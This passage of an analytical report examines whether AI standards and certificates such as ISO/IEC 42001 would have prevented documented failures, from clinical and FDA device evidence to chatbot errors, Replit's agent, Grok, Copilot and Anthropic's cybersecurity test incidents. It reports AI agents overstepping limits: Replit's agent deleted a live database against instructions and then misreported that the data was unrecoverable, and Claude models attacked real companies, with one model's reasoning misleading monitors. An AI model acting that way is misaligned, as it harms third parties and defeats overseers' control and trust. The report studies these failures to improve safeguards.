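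The study also can't show how much the tailoring contributed, because nobody used GPT-4o with generic instructions. The only hint is that clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, when Penda was still revising the instructions, compared with 4% to 7% in later weeks. To separate the effects of local instructions and coaching, Penda could have randomly divided the clinicians with the tool into four groups, with generic or local instructions and with or without coaching. That would have required more than the 57 clinicians who had the tool.

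A later trial in the same network tested whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Penda added no new incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult.

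But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The patients were unevenly spread across clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Treatment failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement. The researchers mention simulations suggesting that a study of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

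A 14-day follow-up also misses some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her find a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the baby home, the mistake might not have caused any trouble within two weeks. The difference may also be small because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended. Clinicians in that study had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, and any who then joined the group without the tool would have kept those habits.

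The experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. So even after Penda's work on the alerts, clinicians' responses to them remained a weak point.

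The tool's safety in these clinics is weak evidence that other uses of GPT-4o would be safe, or that Penda's instructions would be safe in a hospital with different drugs and laboratory tests. Penda was also unusually well prepared, with years of experience in digital records and regular audits of its care. A network without that experience might have more errors to prevent, but fewer people to notice late alerts.

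### Cleared devices and recalls

FDA clearance is a stronger check than a management certificate because the agency reviews the product itself. Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require the manufacturer to follow new patients.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

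*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices. Those without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. They did not adjust for whether the device included hardware, although manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of those that were software alone.

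| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but most of that gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other differences. For a typical imaging device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, both with wide margins of error. Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, but these figures are weak evidence that it does.

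Some of the studies also gave hospitals little usable information. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) reports that, of the 13 recalled devices that had a study, details of the study's design were given for only four and results by age group for only two. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients could rarely have checked whether the evidence applied to its patients.

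Evidence about patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered trial. Only three of those trials tested an outcome that patients would notice, such as survival or ability to carry out daily activities. The total of 34 is far below Ren and colleagues' 505, partly because many clinical studies measure accuracy on stored images and never appear in a trial register. The search could also have missed trials that the FDA's summaries did not link to. Hospitals have no public evidence that a device without a trial would benefit their patients, though it may still work well.

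Recalls are an imperfect measure of performance in use. A manufacturer can recall a device over a minor fault, and a serious fault can go unnoticed if nobody checks the device's answers. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more customers, who would find more faults.

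No study of recalls can show whether clearance itself makes devices safer, because there is no comparable group of uncleared devices on the market. More than nine in ten cleared devices had no recall, so a hospital has some reason to prefer a cleared product, but less reason to assume that the product will suit its own staff and patients. For the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most common type of problem reported was with usage, including people not using the device as its manufacturer expected.

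## Documented failures at well-known organisations

A faulty medical device may at least leave a recall record. When an AI system fails at an airline or a consultancy, the public usually learns about it from a court ruling, a journalist or the company itself, and these accounts seldom mention standards. Four questions help to show what a standard could have done in each case:

1. Which standard, certificate or framework did the organisation hold at the time, and what did it cover?
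2. What failed?
3. Would following the standard fully have required the missing safeguard?
4. Which tailored safeguard would have helped?

Some failures happen because an organisation broke a rule it had adopted. In others, the organisation complied but the standard missed the hazard, or no standard applied. The remedy depends on the cause, since stricter audits can catch a broken rule but do little about a hazard that no rule covers.

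### Wrong advice from chatbots

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

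In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who heard the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

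The standards Air Canada followed are not known. The technology behind its chatbot is also unknown because the airline gave the tribunal no information about it. The airline could not have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, since the standard was not published until December 2023. If the standard had existed, it would have required the airline to assess the chatbot's risks and decide how to monitor it, but not to compare its answers with the refund policy.

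As a tailored safeguard, the airline could have tested the chatbot with questions about fares and refunds, comparing its replies with answers that staff had taken from the current policy. Staff would repeat the test whenever the policy or the chatbot changed. Records of these tests would also have been useful in the tribunal, where the issue was whether this particular advice was accurate. They would have been much more direct evidence of care than a certificate for the airline's management of AI.

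New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that the chatbot told landlords they could reject tenants with housing vouchers, employers they could take a share of workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash. All three were illegal in the city.

Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but defended the chatbot as a pilot and kept it online. The city had warned users that answers could be wrong, but such a warning is of limited use to a shopkeeper who is asking because they don't know the law.

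It is not known whether an outside auditor had examined the chatbot or whether the city had applied NIST's framework to it. The framework already recommended testing systems in conditions similar to their real use. A careful tester who followed that advice would probably have found these errors, because the questions were ordinary. But only someone who knew New York's business laws could have written the right answers. The city's lawyers could have supplied them, and the chatbot could have sent users to an official page on any subject where it failed the test.

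### Missing checks that published guidance already contained

In 2025 Deloitte Australia reviewed a computer system that the country's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published review cited works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

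Deloitte corrected the review in October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported. The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if so, readers could not have used an invented source to check the reasoning behind a recommendation.

The risk was well known by then. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, in which an American federal court penalised two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. It also cites research in which AI tools from two major legal publishers gave false information in more than 17% of queries. Buying a product made for the legal profession would therefore not have removed the need to check its output.

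It is not known whether Deloitte Australia held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time. Deloitte publishes its own Trustworthy AI framework, which includes transparency and reliability. The review fell short on both because it cited invented sources and did not disclose the use of AI. NIST's generative AI profile, published a year earlier, suggests verifying the sources and citations in a system's output. Deloitte needed someone to open each reference rather than a safeguard designed for welfare policy.

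In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software for users, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin managed to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

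That separation is one of the controls listed in ISO 27001, the information security standard. It is not known whether Replit was certified to that standard or to ISO/IEC 42001 at the time. A certified organisation would have struggled to justify leaving out this control for an agent that could delete data. Lemkin's instruction was a tailored safeguard of a sort, but a much weaker one than giving the agent an account without permission to change the live database.

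Some failures take even less expertise to prevent. In 2025, security researchers got into McDonald's AI hiring platform through a test account with the password 123456. According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, the account let them view data linked to 64 million job application records, including transcripts of applicants' conversations with the chatbot. Cyber Essentials requires organisations to change default passwords, and applying that rule to every account would have been enough to stop the researchers from getting in this way.

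### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had several different kinds of failure with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review process. By xAI's own account, then, this was non-compliance with an internal rule. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

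Two months later, Grok posted messages praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software change that had been active for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. This hazard came largely from where Grok was deployed. Anyone on X can draw Grok into a conversation with extremists, whereas the same model in an office would process mostly office documents. xAI could have tested the new instructions on hostile conversations from X, then released them to a small share of users first.

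Around the end of 2025, users began using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI limited the feature to paying customers, then announced in mid-January 2026 that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. British and EU regulators opened investigations.

It is not known whether xAI held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It had signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice in July 2025, but that chapter focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons, not on abusive images. Every deployment should refuse to make sexual images of children, so tailoring safeguards to each use would not have been the main remedy either.

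### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. In March 2025, Microsoft announced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) that Mastermind, an accredited certification body, had certified how Microsoft manages Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* explains that customers seeking their own certificate can draw on Microsoft's, but must hire an assessor to examine their own controls and implementation.

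Microsoft customers can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. In early 2026 Copilot Chat still summarised some labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), and on 3 February Microsoft issued an advisory that blamed a code error.

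In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft says nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The users had written the emails themselves, which limits the harm considerably. But some organisations may apply sensitivity labels because a contract or a law restricts which software can process the text, and the processing itself could then be a breach. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the fault internally and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected.

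The labels were a tailored safeguard, because each customer had decided which of its emails needed protection. TechRepublic reports that the customers had set their policies correctly. The protection failed because it depended on Microsoft's code, which was the same for every customer.

Neowin, a technology news site, reports that Copilot passed its next audit weeks later, in March 2026. The auditor recorded no nonconformities and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*. It is not known whether the auditor looked at the email fault. Even if the auditor did, the result could have been clean, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to find and correct failures, and Microsoft could show that it had investigated the customers' reports and begun to release a fix.

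Full compliance with the standard required testing Copilot, but not necessarily checking that labels worked in every mail folder. On the available evidence, Microsoft complied, but the standard did not cover this hazard. A customer could have tested for it in a few minutes by putting a made-up message labelled confidential in each folder and asking Copilot about it, then repeated the test after each update.

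Customers could do less about a flaw that became public in June. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes it as a way for attackers to steal emails and other data through Copilot. The security company Varonis discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Customers could best have protected themselves by keeping Copilot away from their most sensitive mailboxes, which would have reduced what an attacker could take.

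### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Although these were not customer deployments, Anthropic's later experiments give unusually direct evidence about which safeguards would have worked.

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January, a year before the earliest of the break-ins. The certification body Schellman issued it for the company's "AI management system", which Anthropic said included rigorous testing and monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates from October 2025. Anthropic lists certificates for both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001 on a support page about commercial products, such as its programming interface. It is not known whether either certificate covers tests of unreleased models.

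The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. To measure what the model itself can do, testers switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in released products. Safety then depends on isolating the exercise from the internet. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular, which built the exercises, knew about it.

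| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised the company as real, treated it as part of the exercise and continued |
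| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Continued, while describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic began to look for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. The Opus 4.6 case, from January, was found only in August because the first search had missed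 a set of transcripts.

The first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A shop could be happy with a paint adviser that made serious mistakes that rarely, but one of these six runs alone put malicious software on 15 strangers' systems.

#### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It reasoned that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

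In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, acknowledging in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. Its researchers had since restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had stopped in the original run but continued the attack in most of the repeats.

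Anthropic now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and for recklessness in completing tasks. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

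Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack and the filters are on. This is plausible, but Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, so deployers have reason to be careful with predictions based on similar tests.

#### Which safeguards would have worked

When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A prompt listing the permitted targets might have prevented its attack, but none of the four prompts listed them. Mythos 5 responded so little to new evidence that written instructions look like weak protection against it. Blocking the internet connection would have worked for both models, whatever they concluded about their surroundings. A tester could have confirmed the block before each run by trying to open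 an outside website from the exercise machine.

Other hazards were specific to these exercises. The partner had unknowingly given a fictional company the name of a real website, which a quick search could have revealed. The runs also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had time to stop them.

Anthropic also checked whether its existing and new safeguards would have caught the three main incidents:

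| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack filters in the released Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filter for dangerous actions in Claude Code, a programming tool | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that can stop a run in progress | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught the others but missed Mythos 5, after its reasoning misled them about whether the harm was real |

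The researchers already knew about the incidents when they ran these checks, so the safeguards may do worse on unfamiliar incidents. Still, general filters would probably have prevented all three, and the testers had removed them for a legitimate purpose. A deployer that switches off a general safeguard for a special use needs to test its replacement at least as carefully. Here the replacement was an isolated network, and nobody had verified that it was in place.

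ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify a test of the internet connection. But Help Net Security lists supplier management among the areas covered by the Copilot audit. If the tests fell within the scope of Anthropic's certificate and the auditor's sample, the auditor could have asked how Anthropic knew that its partner's machines were isolated. If Anthropic had no answer, that might have been a nonconformity. It is unclear from the record whether Anthropic failed to comply or complied with a standard that didn't cover the hazard.

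#### Similar cases at other organisations

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* that Google's model had done the same to three companies. Several leading developers had therefore failed to contain the same hazard, which makes it a good subject for a shared standard. Whenever anyone tests a model's hacking ability with its filters off, the standard could require a connection test and a list of permitted targets, both of which an auditor could verify quickly.

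One rule would not suit every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Such a test cannot rely on isolation, so it needs closer monitoring and firm limits on which addresses the model can reach.

*Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) cites security experts who see better operational controls as the main lesson. Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented the incidents, and has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also argues that a model should behave acceptably when other protections fail. An organisation that only uses Claude can do little to ensure this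 beyond limiting what the model can reach.

### How the cases divide

| Case | Standard, certificate or framework at the time | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Not known | No applicable standard: ISO/IEC 42001 did not yet exist |
| New York City, 2023–24 | Not known | No binding AI standard known; NIST's framework was voluntary |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Its own Trustworthy AI framework; certificates not known | Non-compliance with that framework |
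| Replit, 2025 | Not known | Non-compliance if it had adopted ISO 27001's control; otherwise no applicable standard |
| Grok's unauthorised instructions, May 2025 | xAI's own review process | Non-compliance |
| Grok's posts about Hitler, July 2025 | xAI's own review process; certificates not known | Not known |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Safety chapter of the EU code | No applicable AI standard known, though other laws applied |
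| Copilot's labelled emails, 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001, covering Copilot | Compliance that missed the hazard |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001; coverage of the tests not known | Non-compliance or compliance that missed the hazard |

The middle column is often empty because organisations explaining a failure have little reason to mention a certificate. Popchanovska and colleagues distinguish responses that control a risk from those that deny or contest it, and warn that a reported response may never have happened or may not have worked. Air Canada denied responsibility in its defence, although it had already told Moffatt that it would update the chatbot. Microsoft played down the harm and also issued a fix. Anthropic's July explanation was more favourable to its models than the one it reached after six more weeks of work. A customer deciding whether to keep using a product therefore shouldn't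 treat a supplier's first account as final.

At Deloitte, and probably at Replit, better compliance would have been enough, because a published standard or framework already described the missing protection. Preventing New York's errors about tips and vouchers, however, would have required local legal knowledge that no international committee could have put into a standard.

### Why one failure does not settle the question

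The Copilot fault shows that a certificate doesn't guarantee safe operation, but one fault doesn't rule out that certified companies fail less often than uncertified ones.

Suppose that 10% of uncertified companies have a serious AI failure each year, and that certification either halves this rate or has no effect. Someone who considers both possibilities equally likely picks one certified company at random and sees it fail within the year. The chance of this is 5% if certification works and 10% if it doesn't. They should therefore lower their probability that certification works from 50% to 33%, which is a meaningful change but far from enough to conclude that certification has no effect.

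Now suppose the same observer follows 20 certified companies and sees exactly one fail. The chance of that is 38% if certification works and 27% if it doesn't, so the observer should raise the probability that it works to 58%. The single failure is now mild evidence in favour of certification, because the observer has also counted the 19 companies that didn't fail.

The Microsoft and Anthropic cases are not a random sample, because journalists write about companies that fail, especially famous ones. Copilot also has so many users that even a rare fault will affect somebody, and customers or security researchers are likely to find it. A small company with the same certificate could have the same fault for years without anyone reporting it.

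## What surveys and incident databases show

Surveys can include companies whose failures never reach the news, but they rely on what companies report about themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from the Stanford University institute HAI, includes a survey on responsible AI, the usual business term for making AI safe, fair and reliable. HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, but not in China, in 2024 and 2025.

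### What companies say they do

The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Average maturity across organisations rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where level 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and level 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. The typical company therefore had a policy but, by its own account, not yet all the practices needed to carry it out.

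ISO/IEC 42001 influenced decisions about responsible AI at 36% of the organisations, and NIST's framework did so at 33%. Such influence is much weaker than certification, since a company could truthfully report it after borrowing one checklist from the standard.

The leaders also said which risks were relevant to their organisation and which ones it was actively reducing.

| Risk | Relevant | Actively reducing it |
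|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Unintended actions by the AI | 44% | 29% |
| Fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Most organisations that recognised a risk said they were doing something about it, which could mean anything from printing a warning to months of testing. About 70% did not consider fairness relevant. That may be reasonable for a firm that uses AI to draft invoices, but not for one that uses it to choose among job applicants.

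Only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in each year. Among those organisations, the share that rated their own response good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. Yet 25% of respondents in 2025 said that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents. Because so few organisations reported any incidents, many of these respondents were probably giving an impression rather than comparing counts.

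### What researchers find inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In earlier studies, developers often tested for unfair treatment only after a public scandal, or because one employee cared about it. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with set procedures, specialised jobs and internal audits. The improvement that leaders report in surveys is therefore at least partly real.

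But more than 120 of the studies found that staff lacked the expertise or training for this work. In finance, recruitment and health care, companies often required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to defend their model. Those results would also have given an auditor plenty of evidence that testing had been done.

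Deng and colleagues also found that companies had adopted general toolkits and guidelines faster than anyone had adapted them to particular products and fields. Some practitioners did adapt them, including data scientists and product managers who rewrote fairness checklists to fit their own work. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on a workshop and a review of earlier projects, similarly reports that general toolkits often fall short in high-stakes fields. It adds that many organisations deploy systems without a clear plan for evaluating them afterwards.

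Even this research relies mostly on what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people in their working environment and two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia.

### Trusting a supplier's compliance

A company that buys AI usually has to rely on the supplier's documents. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for an hour each. Ten described "having to have blind faith in third-party compliance", and eleven said the industry relied too much on good faith and assumptions. Participants felt that they could not really verify how a supplier worked, even by visiting its offices.

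Two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve a client. The researchers also heard that some auditors for certificates such as ISO 27001 gave the company a chance to respond to problems before officially recording them. This isn't necessarily improper, because the first stage of a certification audit is meant to reveal gaps before the second. It is more worrying alongside another complaint, that employees' bonuses could depend on obtaining the certificate.

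The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and none was a machine learning engineer, so the figure of ten out of 15 can't be generalized to two thirds of the industry. The interviews do show how the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues measured in Gujarat can look to people inside technology companies. Three participants thought ISO standards were no longer sufficient and wanted real-time technical checks of AI systems.

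### Scores for developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most powerful models publish their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that matched the best existing score on each criterion would have received 54%.

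The SaferAI researchers chose a deliberately demanding benchmark, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages only 18% of its risks. Some scores were still strikingly low, with all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept and seven at zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

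Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in the documents, not what they do. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, despite committing to share its evaluation results. Conversely, a company with good practices but a vague document would score lower than its practices deserve. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more kinds of evidence, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

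The researchers also did not judge whether a company had chosen sensible limits. A company could still earn points for a danger threshold set too high to be useful, much as South earned a certificate with its lenient limit on missed emergencies. The results also call for caution because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment.

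*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) examined what eleven of the same developers had published about monitoring their models after release. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The others may have one they haven't described.

### The study of 480 incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to include it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the database to examine whether organisations met duties that apply after an AI system goes into use. The study selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records, leaving out cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes.

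They then used software to search the reports and the database's fields for signs that an organisation had met provisions of the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law). For example, they counted words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn a system.

| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 of the AI Act | 77.1% of 480 |
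| No evidence of a serious-incident report under Article 73 | 82.9% of those where it applied |
| System recalled, suspended or removed | 57.5% |
| Too little evidence to judge compliance with the GDPR | 92.2% of 219 |
| Problem found by internal monitoring | 5.0% of 480 |

The 77.1% figure is closer to a measure of what journalists write about than of how many organisations failed to monitor their systems. A reporter who discovers that a chatbot gives illegal advice has little reason to describe the software its owner uses to check for errors. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise that missing documentation could reflect a real failure or a gap in reporting. But they describe the 77.1% as non-compliance with the AI Act, while mostly putting missing information under the GDPR in a separate category for insufficient evidence. The apparent difference between the two laws may therefore come largely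 from how they coded missing information.

Article 72 also covers only high-risk systems, and the duties for those systems are not yet in force. The researchers nevertheless applied it to all 480 incidents, some from years before the EU adopted the Act. They say their coding is no substitute for a legal judgement, but "non-compliance" is still a misleading term for conduct that predates the law.

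Another headline figure is that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The remaining 0.4% could be 2 of all 480 incidents, but it matches no whole number of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied. So the researchers seem to have counted incidents outside the law's scope as lacking an assessment. They also left impact assessments out of their list of how they coded each provision.

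#### Incidents found by internal monitoring

Mumtaz and colleagues' main recommendation is that organisations start with continuous monitoring. They base this on a comparison of incidents by who found them. They judged 21 of the 24 incidents found by internal monitoring (87.5%) to be at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 24 of the 456 found by journalists, users or other outsiders (5.3%).

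The comparison is partly circular. The researchers judged whether an organisation had complied with Article 72 from mentions of monitoring and from how the incident came to light. An organisation whose internal monitoring had found the incident was therefore likely to count as compliant. Similarly, a teacher who based grades partly on attendance would find that students who attended more got better grades, even if the lessons taught them nothing.

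The researchers' statistical test shows the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a circular definition would also produce one. They warn that 24 incidents is a small sample, and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways. They don't mention the overlap in definitions. Their comparison under the NIST framework, 95.8% against 58.1%, is less affected by this overlap because only one of the five provisions they used concerns monitoring.

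The finding that internal monitoring caught only 5% of problems has a different weakness, which is that the database omits faults that organisations find and fix quietly. Suppose that half of the problems found by outsiders become public, but only 2% of those found internally do. The 456 incidents found by outsiders would then represent 912 problems, and the 24 found internally would represent 1,200, so internal monitoring would have found 57% of the total.

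Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Those incidents may have been quite different from those reported in the news, but the figure shows how much findings depend on which incidents researchers study.

Internal monitoring may still be as valuable as Mumtaz and colleagues believe. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins by searching its own records. But the study of 480 incidents better supports the narrower conclusion that the public can rarely tell from published accounts whether an organisation was monitoring its AI.

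### Failures without a denominator

According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The database counts incidents but not the uses in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, for example, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%.

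The count also depends on how each database collects cases. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and favours English-language news and prominent events. The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news reports in several languages and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026.

The same problem would make a simple comparison of certified and uncertified organisations unreliable. Suppose a database held 100 incidents, 20 of them at certified organisations. If those organisations accounted for half of all AI use, their incident rate would be a quarter of the others' rate. If they accounted for a tenth of use, their rate would be more than twice as high as the others'. Large companies may also be more likely both to have certificates and to attract press coverage, which would make certification look worse than it is.

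Researchers would struggle even to identify the 20, because the database's records name the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but not usually the certificates an organisation held. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents and found only 48 with an official response from an organisation involved. They agree with critics that news reports seldom contain enough detail for engineers to learn what went wrong.

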